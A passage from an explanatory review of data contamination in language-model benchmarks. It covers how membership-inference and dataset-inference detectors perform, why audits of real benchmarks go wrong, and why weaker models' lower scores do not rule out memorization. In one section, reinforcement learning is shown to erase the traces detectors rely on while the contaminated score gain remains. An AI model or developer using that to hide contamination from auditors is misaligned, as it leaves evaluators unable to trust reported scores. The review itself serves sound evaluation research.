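| zlib | Probabilities | 0.759 | 0.771 | 0.550 |
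| Min-K% | Probabilities | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.879 |
| Loss | Probabilities | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.849 |

On whole datasets, the new method nearly matched CoDeC without using probabilities. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms at 5%, it detected 116 of 129 datasets that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that were not. The next-best text-only method detected 51. Lau and colleagues do not report results on reworded copies of training data. Their score depends on predicting exact tokens, so rewording would probably weaken it, although familiarity with a dataset's style might still affect the score.

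The method did not give reliable results on commercial frontier models. Lau and colleagues tried it on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, at a total cost of no more than $133. The Claude models usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text. Without added context, they did this in about 93% of their replies and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Their scores mostly reflected whether they had replied this way.

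The other three models' scores did not clearly separate old material from new. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.42 on Wikipedia articles, which developers routinely use for training, but 0.48 on Reddit posts and 0.52 on competition problems from 2026, long after its release. Lau and colleagues explain that stronger models already predict most tokens correctly, so context changes few of their predictions. The method also requires the tester to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some developers no longer allow on newer models.

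### When seen and unseen texts differ in date or topic

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need texts the model was trained on and texts it was not. For the second set, they often use material published after the model's training cutoff. But newer texts also mention new events, products and people, and they may come from different websites or have a different format.

Suppose a researcher compares case reports from 2018 with reports from 2026. Many of the newer reports mention drugs that did not exist in 2018, so a program could separate the two sets well by searching for those drug names, without using the model. A detector that reacts to unfamiliar words would seem to detect memorization when it was detecting the reports' dates.

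Fu and colleagues found the same problem with topics. A loss-based detector had a high AUC when the texts Pythia had seen came from a more predictable source than the unseen texts, and a low AUC when they came from a less predictable one, so it was mostly measuring how predictable each source was.

Lau and colleagues tested how much this problem affected their own comparison. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish seen from unseen datasets using only their words and letter sequences, with no language model output. Its AUC was 0.718, higher than that of SimMIA, SA-MIA, Min-K% and loss, even though it could not have measured memorization.

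In the random-exposure experiment, Lau and colleagues removed this problem by choosing at random which of 16 text collections to train on, so date and topic could no longer systematically reveal what a model had seen. They fine-tuned 14 models on four such selections. Their method's AUC fell to 0.858, and its lead over SA-MIA shrank from 0.390 to 0.023. Counting how often a model predicted the next token correctly, without any added context, gave a higher AUC, 0.935, with the same number of queries.

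However, this setting has its own bias toward simple measures such as loss, because fine-tuning on a few datasets leaves a stronger trace than pretraining on a huge mixture. The two experiments also used different models and datasets, so the fall in AUC does not measure the effect of dates alone.

A smaller experiment shows that the new score responds to training. It used GSM8K and MBPP, which a text classifier can tell apart perfectly. The score barely separated them when a model had trained on neither (AUC 0.511) or both (AUC 0.529). When the model had trained on only one, the AUC was about 0.95.

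### Verdicts on datasets and on single items

Most of the high AUCs are for whole datasets. A detector that is almost useless on one text can work on a large collection because small differences add up. Suppose its AUC on single texts is 0.55 and its scores follow a normal distribution. The average seen text then scores only 0.18 standard deviations above the average unseen text. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

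√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045,

so the difference is about four standard errors. With 100 of each it is only 1.3, which could easily be chance.

A researcher who wants to remove memorized items from a test has to classify each item, which is much harder. At a 5% false alarm rate, Lau and colleagues' method detected 17.3% of the texts the model had seen, and CoDeC detected 35.0%. If a model had trained on 100 of 1,000 test items, Lau and colleagues' method would flag about 17 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged items would be false alarms, and 83 items the model had trained on would remain in the test.

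A correct finding that a model trained on a benchmark does not establish that it saw the test questions. The model may have trained only on the benchmark's published training questions, as developers often intend.

### Audits of real benchmarks

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested whether detectors can make this distinction. They used three methods on models with up to 27 billion parameters to determine whether each model had trained on a particular part of a dataset. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct, counting ambiguous results as failures.

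Besides CoDeC, they tested LLM Dataset Inference, which combines several probability scores and checks whether the suspect texts look more familiar to the model than comparable unseen texts. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference works similarly but has a language model write the comparison texts. The last row of the table shows how many verdicts would be correct if the tester always answered that the model had not trained on the texts.

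| Method | Pythia, parts of its pretraining data | OLMo 2, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 18 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
| Always answering no | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

CoDeC flagged both the training and the held-out texts in every Pythia test. Its near-perfect AUC in Zawalski and colleagues' experiments therefore shows that it can distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones, but does not show that it can identify which texts of the same kind a model was trained on.

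LLM Dataset Inference did well on Pythia, where the comparison texts closely matched the suspect ones. On OLMo 2, it flagged the training questions of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, but of these, the model had trained only on the GSM8K questions. A benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style, and the method may have mistaken such differences for exposure, so even its correct result on GSM8K is not very convincing.

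Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs more text than a benchmark usually provides. It could not run on the GSM8K test questions, which accounts for three of its failures on OLMo 2. On Pythia, it went from 12 to 23 correct verdicts out of 32 when the comparison texts came from a generator trained on far more data.

The results on medical models are most relevant to patient cases. LLM Dataset Inference did not detect exposure to MedQA's training questions in any of the seven models that had trained on them. It detected exposure to MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, in four of the seven. It never wrongly flagged the test questions of either benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot replace open records of what a model trained on.

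### Reasoning models after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which leading models now go through, can hide the traces that detectors rely on. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on worked solutions to half the questions in six math and science benchmarks. Detectors could initially distinguish these questions from the other half. The best detector, a reference method, had an average AUC of 0.891, compared with 0.755 for loss.

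After reinforcement learning on other problems, these averages fell to 0.801 and 0.613. Further training brought the loss and Min-K% methods close to chance. The model had become more confident in its answers to both seen and unseen questions, which shrank the difference between them. Wang and colleagues trace this to a standard component of many reinforcement learning algorithms, so a developer could erase evidence of contamination unintentionally.

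The contaminated model kept its advantage after the evidence of contamination disappeared, averaging 45.6% on the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a clean model after the same kind of reinforcement learning. This is more worrying because Kocyigit found that reinforcement learning can revive a faded gain from contamination. The same stage of training might therefore restore the benefit while hiding the contamination that caused it.

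Detectors did even worse when contamination was the last stage of training. Wang and colleagues further trained four finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with full written reasoning. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%. The average AUCs of the ten detectors, calculated separately for each model, ranged only from 0.46 to 0.66. Detection based on peaked outputs, a signal that might in principle survive rewording, had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.56.

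The models also became more confident on the questions left out of training, much as Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved on murder mysteries they had not seen. A detector that compares seen and unseen questions will find little difference if training helps with both. The tester also lacks the reasoning text used in training, so has to score the model's own answers instead.

These averages are imprecise because some of the benchmarks are small. An AIME competition has 30 problems, so each comparison uses 15 seen and 15 unseen problems, and the AUC of a detector that only guesses has a standard error of about 0.11. The models were also small by current standards, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers also release earlier versions of their models, from before reinforcement learning weakened the evidence, so that outsiders can test them.

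## Does a weaker model's lower score rule out memorization?

Suppose a researcher gives the Bergen question to two models. The stronger one diagnoses lead poisoning, and the weaker one suggests Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. She can't search their training data, but the case report is on the public web, so both models were probably trained on it. If training on the report were enough to produce the right answer, the weaker model should have got it right too. She concludes that the stronger model worked out the diagnosis.

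A model could get a single question right by luck, so researchers usually make this argument about whole tests. In its strongest version, developers train their models on much the same public text, so if the test items leaked into one model's training data, they probably leaked into every model's. Yet the scores differ widely, and the models that do best on the test also tend to do best on other tasks. The differences must then come from something the models don't share, such as ability.

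The argument requires no extra experiments, because most studies test several models anyway. But it assumes that the models saw the same items and remember them equally well. The second assumption is usually false. Even if both were true, memory could still account for much of the stronger model's score.

### Three versions of the argument

In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 open-weight models on 326,100 medical questions, nearly all in Chinese. Models trained to reason at length before answering scored 20 to 40 percentage points higher than general-purpose models of similar or larger size. Bi and colleagues argue that this advantage would be surprising if high scores came only from memorized questions and answers. Any model whose training data contained the questions could have memorized them, largely regardless of how its developer trained it.

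They call this argument "suggestive but not probative". Memorization might have raised every model's score by a similar amount, while reasoning ability determined the ranking. They could not check for this because the developers had not documented their training data in enough detail.

Training a model to reason may also make memorized answers easier to retrieve. Similarly, in Kocyigit's experiments, later training brought back a gain from contamination that had faded.

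The models probably did not have equal exposure to the exam questions, either. Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.0% on US licensing questions but only 52.0% on the Chinese exams, while DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 95.5% and 81.5%. Llama may have done worse on the Chinese exams because it trained on less Chinese medical text, which would also have given it fewer chances to memorize the questions. A fairer test would compare a reasoning model with the general model it was built from, such as Alibaba's QwQ 32B and Qwen2.5 32B, because they share pretraining data.

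*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses a smaller model in a different way. The researchers searched GPT-3's training data for text that overlapped with PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. They flagged 29% of the questions. GPT-3's accuracy was 3 points lower on the remaining questions than on the full set, so it must have been about 3 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the others.

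Contamination could explain the drop on PIQA, but a model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop. Because the smaller model had much less capacity to memorize, the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier. They said they "cannot rigorously prove this hypothesis", and they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

This is a better use of a smaller model because it compares flagged and unflagged questions within each model instead of comparing total scores. But it still works only if the smaller model has memorized little of the test. A model 25 times smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, has about 7 billion, and later experiments found that models much smaller than that can memorize test items.

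*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) applies the argument to a test in which models fill in missing passages from public texts. Scores varied considerably, and some small models beat much larger ones. The paper says this fits differences in ability better than "uniform memorization effects". But memorization can vary between models, and a small model could even beat a large one because its training data contained more copies of the texts.

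### Memory and model size

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured verbatim recall in GPT-Neo, a family of models that all trained on the same collection of text. They gave each model the beginning of a training text and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of successful completions by 19 percentage points. The largest model had 6 billion parameters and the smallest 125 million, a ratio of 48, so the trend implies a difference of about

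19 × log₁₀(48) ≈ 32 points.

Larger models might be better at predicting any text, so Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the texts, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, and larger GPT-2 models did little better than smaller ones, so the larger GPT-Neo models' higher scores came mainly from memorization. The sample deliberately included many texts that appeared repeatedly in the training data, so the percentages would be lower for ordinary text.

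*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that larger models memorize faster during training and forget less. Experiments that measure test scores give more direct evidence about whether models recall answers.

In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same 325 billion tokens, then repeated parts of the training with test sentences and their translations mixed in. This contamination raised translation scores by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one on BLEU, a 0 to 100 scale of how closely a translation matches a reference. On average, the larger model gained 2.5 times as much. The researchers used only one initialization and one ordering of the training data, and they warn that the trend may not continue beyond 8 billion parameters.

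Training on the test sentences had no measurable effect on translation from Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages that the researchers had left out of the rest of the training data. Even after seeing 100 copies of them, the larger model scored below 2 on all three languages. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language before it can use translations it has seen, so a weak model's low score is poor evidence about whether its training data contained the test.

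In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues planted items from MMLU, PIQA and other benchmarks in the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose how many copies of each item to include, from 0 to 256. With the same number of copies, the larger model memorized more strongly on every task, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that larger models gain more from the same number of copies.

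The larger Hubble model was also more capable. After 500 billion tokens of training, the smaller model scored 25.7% on MMLU in a general evaluation and the larger one scored 53.9%, where guessing gives 25%. A researcher comparing their scores on a leaked test could not tell how much of the larger model's lead came from skill and how much from better memory.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, studied accidental contamination in four Llama models and three Pythia models on 13 benchmarks. They compared each model's score on a full benchmark with its score on the items that did not overlap with its training data. For around half of the model-benchmark combinations, larger models seemed to benefit more from the overlap. On some benchmarks, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the larger Llama models benefited less, probably because they could already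 answer most of the questions.

The Pythia models showed no measurable gain from overlap between their training data and GSM8K, MATH or MBPP, although the loosest criteria flagged up to about 90% of the items as overlapping. Some of these overlaps were probably just common phrases. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models may also have lacked the capacity to benefit from the overlap.

One GSM8K problem is to find how many wheels are left over after someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The closest match in Llama's training data shared only the words "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama models solved the problem, but the two smaller ones did not. The larger models may have benefited from an overlap too small for the smaller ones to use, or they may just have been better at arithmetic.

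Larger models do not always memorize more. *Shared Path* (2025) reports that larger models memorized more in a GPT-style family, but that the largest mT5 model tested, which has a different architecture, memorized less. Zawalski and colleagues found that the largest models tended to have much lower CoDeC scores, but a low score does not show that a model recalls fewer answers.

### Forgetting with more training data

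Models can also forget test items, and how much depends on their size and how long they train. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They planted questions from seven benchmarks in the training data and held back 10,000 others for comparison. When all the models trained on 7 billion tokens, putting four copies of a question in the training data raised accuracy by 5 points for the smallest model and 20 points for the largest.

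More training on fresh text reduced these gains. Bordt and colleagues compared the amount of training with the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. When the smallest model trained on twice the recommended amount, 12 copies raised its accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the recommended amount, 12 copies had no detectable effect.

In another run, the researchers put all the copies in an early stretch of training. As the model continued training on new text, it eventually lost the whole advantage, even for questions it had seen 144 times. When it instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, part of the memory remained.

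They also added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 7B. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, though about 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. OLMo 7B is about the size of the smaller model in the GPT-3 comparison, so a model of that size can memorize PIQA questions, at least temporarily.

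In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the forgetting result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the recommended amount. Four copies raised accuracy by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. They also trained three other models, with 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and again found that the effect of contamination increased with model size.

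These results are a good reason to doubt that a few copies of a test item have much effect on a modern model, since developers now often train far beyond the Chinchilla recommendation. But that reason doesn't depend on how weaker models score. Forgetting weakens the argument from weaker models' lower scores, because a model can see an item and retain nothing useful.

Forgetting may also affect small models more. When Bordt and colleagues compared OLMo 7B with a version about one-sixth its size, the larger model needed about six times as many tokens to forget as much. Developers often train several sizes of a model on the same data, which gives the smallest one the most text per parameter. In Hubble, 500 billion tokens was roughly 22 times the recommended amount for the smaller model and 3.7 times for the larger. The smaller model could therefore have forgotten items that the larger one still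 remembered. Schaeffer and colleagues found the opposite trend among much smaller models, where the larger ones lost their advantage more readily as training went further beyond the Chinchilla-recommended amount.

The timing of exposure matters too. Wei and colleagues found that their final model had not retained items planted only in the first quarter of training, but had memorized items planted only in the last quarter more strongly than items spread throughout. Kocyigit and colleagues instead found the largest final gains when the copies were spread out. Either way, a model may retain little from a single copy of an obscure case report seen early in training. A famous case discussed in many textbooks and forum posts would keep reappearing, giving the model less chance to forget it. Bordt and colleagues caution that models may forget uniquely identifying information differently from benchmark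 questions.

### Why both explanations predict the same ranking

A simple formula shows how skill and memory combine. Let k be the share of items a model can solve by skill, f the share it saw in training, and r the share of seen items whose answers it recalls. If recall is equally likely for items the model can and cannot solve, then

score = k + (1 − k)fr.

The second term counts items that the model can't solve but answers from memory.

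Suppose that half of a test leaked to two models, so f = 0.5 for both. The stronger model can solve 60% of the items and recalls half of those it saw. The weaker one can solve 40% and recalls a tenth. Their scores are

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

and

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.43.

If two models score 70% and 43% on a test, those scores could reflect skill alone, or memorization could have added 10 points to the stronger model's score and 3 points to the weaker model's. The 27-point difference is the same in both cases, so it doesn't rule out memorization.

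Equal recall would not solve the problem. If the weaker model also recalled half of the items it saw, it would score 0.55, still well below 0.70. With equal exposure and recall, the difference in scores is

(1 − fr) × (difference in skill),

which is 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 here. Memory makes the gap smaller, but the more skilled model stays ahead unless both models recall the whole test.

Bordt and colleagues' data show the same pattern in real models. The next table compares their smallest and largest models, each trained on the amount of text recommended for its size. The researchers reported the accuracies, and the recall rates come from the formula with f = 1, since the models saw all the planted questions.

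| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters: accuracy (%) | Implied recall (r) | 1.6 billion parameters: accuracy (%) | Implied recall (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2 | – | 52.1 | – |
| 4 | 48.1 | 0.10 | 67.6 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 56.9 | 0.25 | 82.3 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 80.7 | 0.67 | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| 144 | 96.5 | 0.94 | 95.4 | 0.90 |

After 4 to 32 copies of each question, the smaller model scored lower than the larger one, although both had seen the questions equally often. After four copies, it scored 48.1%, which was lower than the larger model's score on questions that neither had seen. A researcher who took that 48.1% as evidence against memorization would have missed the larger model's 15.5-point gain from contamination.

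The smaller model caught up only at 144 copies, when both models answered nearly every question correctly. A weaker model's low score is therefore good evidence against one kind of contamination, in which developers repeat the whole test so often in the training data that every model learns nearly all of it.

For more ordinary contamination, Bayes' rule shows how little the researcher should change her mind. Suppose she starts with a 40% chance that contamination has raised the stronger model's score. She thinks the stronger model would come out ahead with probability 0.95 if this is true and 0.98 if it is not. After seeing it come out ahead, the chance that contamination has raised its score is

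(0.40 × 0.95) ÷ (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.98) ≈ 0.39.

The probability of contamination has fallen by only about one percentage point. It would fall to 10% only if the observed ranking were six times as likely without contamination as with it.

Testing more models does not help much. Even ten independent comparisons with these probabilities would reduce the chance to only about 33%. Real comparisons are not independent, because the same link between size, skill and memory could produce all of them.

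### What the argument does establish

If a weaker model has definitely trained on the test items and still scores poorly, exposure alone isn't enough for a high score. This refutes the claim that any model can pass a public test just because the test is on the web. But the weaker model's low score doesn't show that the stronger model would have scored as high without exposure.

With an extra assumption, the argument can also put a lower limit on the stronger model's skill. In the example, the weaker model scored 0.43, so it can't have recalled the answers to more than 43% of the items. If the stronger model recalled no larger a share of the test than that, its skill must be at least

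(0.70 − 0.43) ÷ (1 − 0.43) ≈ 0.47.

If the stronger model remembers no more answers than the weaker one, memory could account for up to 23 points of its score, and it must have solved at least 47% of the items by skill. But the experiments on model size suggest that stronger models often remember more. In that case the limit no longer holds, because a model could score 0.70 without any skill by recalling 70% of the answers.

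To strengthen the argument, researchers would need to show that both models trained on the same items about equally often. Comparing two sizes of an open model with published training data would come closest to meeting this condition. Researchers would also need to measure how well each model recalls the answers instead of assuming that recall is equal.

The best way to do this is to compare seen and unseen items in each model. In the example, the stronger model would score 0.80 on seen items and 0.60 on unseen ones, while the weaker model would score 0.46 and 0.40. Two clean models would show no difference. The recall rate follows from

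r = (seen − unseen) ÷ (1 − unseen),

which gives 0.5 for the stronger model and 0.1 for the weaker one. With 500 items of each kind, the stronger model's 20-point gap would be about seven standard errors from zero. The weaker model's 6-point gap would be only about two, so measuring its recall precisely would take a larger test.

The seen and unseen items must be equally difficult. The GPT-3 paper raised doubts about this for PIQA. Wei and colleagues ensured it by choosing at random which items to plant, but outsiders can't do that with a finished commercial model. A developer could, by running the planting experiment proposed earlier on both a large and a small model.

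Comparing the stronger model's scores on seen and unseen items could change the researcher's mind far more than a ranking could. Suppose the model does equally well on both, a result with probability 0.95 if memory has not raised its score and 0.10 if it has. The researcher's estimate of the chance that memory raised the score would then fall from 40% to about 7%.

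## Other indirect arguments that a model did not memorize the test

Few studies compare seen and unseen items in the same model. Researchers more often defend a score by citing a feature of the model's behavior or the test's source that seems inconsistent with memorization. Such a feature is evidence against memorization only if memorization would have made it less likely.

### The model cannot recite or name the test

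In *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone*, Piterman, Dery and colleagues (2026) tested three of Google's Gemini models on 36 video clips and 42 sound recordings of actors expressing emotions. The clips show the actors from the neck down and the recordings contain meaningless sentences, so the models had to rely on gestures or tone of voice. The best model chose the right emotion 71.4% of the time for gestures and 47.1% for voices, compared with 77.1% and 45.2% for people.

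The clips and recordings came from two collections called EU-Emotion. Before the test, Piterman and colleagues checked whether the models knew these collections, without showing them any of the material. They asked the models to name the collections from descriptions, give items or actors from established emotion datasets, and label short descriptions of typical clips. No model showed specific knowledge of EU-Emotion, although some identified a similar collection, RAVDESS. Piterman and colleagues give this lack of specific knowledge as one reason to think the models had not memorized the test.

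The argument assumes that a model with stored answers could also name or describe the test. But recalling an answer here depends on a link between a particular clip and an emotion, and seeing the clip might trigger that link even if a description of the collection does not. The prompts also seem to have failed to elicit names the models had probably learned. No model named either collection. Journal articles have described one since 2016 and the other since 2019, so the training data probably included both names.

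How much a failed recall test means depends on how often the test succeeds when a model has memorized the items. Suppose a reader starts with a 40% chance that memory raised the score. If the prompts would reveal such memory only 10% of the time and never give a false alarm, a failure changes her estimate to

(0.40 × 0.90) ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 1.00) = 0.375.

If the prompts would reveal memorization 80% of the time, her estimate would fall to about 12%. Researchers could measure this rate by trying the prompts on an open model whose training data they can search.

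The result also depends on the task the researcher gives the model. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested GPT-4o on 513 MMLU questions. GPT-4o reproduced a hidden wrong answer option exactly for 15.6% of the questions and filled in a missing word for 62.1%. A model can often guess a missing word from context, so the 62.1% figure probably overstates memorization. The 15.6% figure may understate it, because a model can remember a question and its answer without remembering the wrong options.

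Asking a model whether a test was in its training data is even less informative. The model has no list of its training documents to check, so its answer may be wrong whether it is yes or no.

Successful recall doesn't prove that memory raised the score, either. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites work by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorized test items, but this didn't change their answers.

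A model's failure to recite the original text is stronger evidence against memorization when the task is to supply missing text, as in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*. Fewer than 0.15% of about 1.28 million responses closely matched the original wording, and no model exceeded 0.30%. Models that had memorized many of these passages word for word would probably have reproduced more of them. However, a model that remembers a passage's content but not its wording can still write a good replacement in different words.

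### The errors do not fit memorization

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* compares the models' errors with the errors expected if they had memorized the cases. For each of 67 published cases, four models had to report and interpret the hearing test results, give a diagnosis and recommend what to do next. The test results came as images, including audiograms, which are graphs of the quietest sounds a patient can hear at different pitches.

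| Task | Average score (out of 100) | Answers with a critical error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test results | 67.9 | 35.4 |
| Diagnosis | 67.8 | 3.7 |
| Recommendations | 89.7 | 0.0 |

The researchers argue that a model familiar with a textbook case should do better at reporting the case's test results. The models instead made most of their critical errors when reporting these results, the opposite of what the researchers would expect from memorization.

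This argument deserves some weight because its prediction could have failed. The models were poor at reading numbers from the images, so if they had reported the right numbers anyway, memory would have been the obvious explanation. Their errors are evidence that they were not reciting the published test results.

But the models could easily have remembered the diagnoses without the hearing thresholds. A diagnosis is only a few words long, and a case discussion may repeat it several times. The thresholds are a long series of numbers that may appear only once, or only in a graph that the developer left out of the training text.

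A low score on one task also doesn't show that memory failed to help with it. Suppose models with no memory of the cases would score 55 on test results, 60 on diagnosis and 88 on recommendations, and memory adds 13, 8 and 2 points. The scores would be 68, 68 and 90, almost exactly what the researchers found. Memory would have helped most with test results, as the researchers predicted, but that task would still have one of the two lowest scores. The scoring rules also lowered the actual score for test results, because an answer with a seriously wrong test value could get no higher than a D. Of the 97 answers about test results that received a D, 95 contained a critical error.

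The researchers also compared the models with two audiologists on 16 cases. The audiologists made a critical error in 1 of 32 answers about the test results, while the models did so in 52 of 64. The researchers argue that memorization cannot explain failures that people do not share. This is true, but the concern is that memorization explains some of the models' successes. The researchers also deliberately chose many cases that the models had failed, which would tend to exclude any that the models had memorized.

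Error patterns that follow item difficulty can be equally ambiguous. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data than hard ones, which specialists write in controlled settings. If so, a model may do well on easy items and badly on hard ones because of skill, memory or both.

Withholding the images would be a more direct test. If a model still reported many of the exact thresholds from the written history alone, it would almost certainly have memorized them. Researchers could also redraw an audiogram with different thresholds and check whether the model reports the published ones.

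### The answers vary in wording and length

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) gave 1,485 problems from five public benchmarks to 31 models. On 115 of the problems, small models were more accurate than large ones, by an average of 28.4 points. Hakim attributes this to the large models making errors in long answers. In a follow-up, telling four of the larger models to be brief raised their accuracy on these problems by 26.3 points.

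To rule out memorization as the cause, Hakim measured how much the answers varied. Between 89% and 100% of them were unique, depending on the benchmark. Their lengths had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.31 to 1.21. Hakim treats values below 0.15 as a sign of memorization.

However, Hakim compared answers from different models, and each model answered each problem once, always choosing the most likely next token. Suppose four models have all memorized the diagnosis in the Bergen case. One answers in 5 tokens, and the others add explanations and use 20, 60 and 115 tokens. The mean is 50 tokens and the standard deviation is about 43, so the coefficient of variation is 0.85. All four answers are unique and their lengths vary widely, even though every model recalled the same diagnosis.

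A model that memorized a test item should give similar answers when asked repeatedly, but different models that memorized it need not use the same words. Similar answers from one model are still hard to interpret, because a model that reliably works out the solution will also repeat it. Wang and colleagues found that a detector based on such repetition did little better than guessing on contaminated reasoning models.

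Hakim also classified 100 wrong answers from large models. The most common type was long, faulty reasoning. Depending on the benchmark, 12% to 24% of the errors were suspiciously short, which Hakim takes as a possible sign of memorization. But wrong answers are weak evidence of whether a model remembered the answers it got right. Neither check should change a reader's estimate of how much memory contributed.

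The experiment with brief answers is better evidence that long answers cause errors, but it doesn't rule out memorization, because a short answer leaves fewer steps in which a mistake could replace a remembered solution.

### The test uses many prompt formats

In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on ten datasets of table tasks. They presented each table in 35 versions, using seven text formats (such as HTML and JSON) and changes such as shuffling the rows or swapping rows and columns. They expect a model's memory of an example to depend on its exact phrasing. If a model succeeds on only one of the 35 versions because it memorized that one, it earns about 3% of the credit.

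But the 35 versions change only the table's layout, while the wording of the question and the contents of the cells stay the same. A model that has memorized the answer to "What was the only year Keene won Class AA?" could give that year and earn full credit in all 35 versions. Singh's experiment with invented keys had the same weakness, and the benefit of training there carried over almost completely to paraphrases. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably trained on many of the Wikipedia tables and say they cannot rule out contamination.

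We can check their assumption against their results. If models remembered the tables only in the format of the training data, that format should usually produce the best scores. Format did affect scores on individual examples. Even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent model, the best and worst scores on an example differed by an average of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. But no format was consistently best across models and datasets. This is weak evidence against memory tied to one format, but it isn't evidence for or against memory that works in every format.

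Using many formats makes a score depend less on an arbitrary choice of layout. But this method has the same weakness as a zero gap after rewording when used as evidence against memorization, because the model may still recall the answer despite the change. Researchers could test for memorization directly by asking the questions without the tables, or by changing the year in the table and checking whether the model still gives the original year.

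### Models with different cutoffs score alike

*A systematic evaluation of in-context learning in large language models*, by Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether language models can classify antibodies from their amino acid sequences. In one task, a model receives 16 or 32 labeled examples and predicts whether another antibody binds to the virus that causes COVID-19. To check for contamination, the researchers used data published in 2022 and compared a version of GPT-4 whose knowledge cutoff was September 2021 with two versions whose cutoff was December 2023.

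With 16 examples, only one of the two later versions differed significantly from the earlier one. With 32 examples, the later versions either did not differ significantly from it or did significantly worse. Fung and colleagues conclude that contamination probably did not influence their results.

This reasoning assumes that the versions differ only in the data they could have been trained on. But on an easier antibody task in the same study, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 beat the April 2024 version in every setting but one, although both have the same cutoff. If a later version is 5 points worse at a task but gains 5 points from memorization, it will score the same as the earlier version, and the comparison will miss the memorization. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* also points out that newer models are often both more capable and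 more exposed to the test, so a higher score does not prove contamination.

The comparison also has little statistical power, as do many date comparisons in medicine. Each test set had only 100 antibodies. Suppose that one version is right and the other wrong on 20 of them. If the versions are equally accurate overall, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(0.20 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.045,

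or 4.5 points. The true difference would have to be about 13 points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would detect a 5-point gain from memory only about one time in five. They ran each prompt five times, but this only averages out randomness in the models' answers and does not add antibodies to the test.

A third set of data, published after both cutoffs, would separate memory from other differences between the versions. Researchers could then calculate

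(later − earlier, data from between the cutoffs) − (later − earlier, data from after both cutoffs).

In the example with the weaker later version, this gives 0 − (−5) = 5 points, which is the gain from memory.

Fung and colleagues also found that, without labeled examples in the prompt, the models did no better than guessing on this task. This is better evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized most of the labels should have scored much higher. It does not rule out a small amount of memorization, since guessing gives 50% accuracy and recalling a tenth of the labels would raise that only to 55%.

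### The score is imperfect or the source is restricted

Piterman and colleagues also argue that the Gemini models' imperfect scores and systematic errors make memorization unlikely. This assumes that a model trained on a test would learn nearly all the answers. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three full copies of six benchmarks, mixed with 10,000 other examples. It averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% for a model trained on 15,000 clean examples. On problems from a 2023 math competition, both models scored 77.5%, so three copies of every problem had brought no visible gain. If the difference in averages came entirely from recall, the formula used for the weaker-model argument gives a recall rate of only

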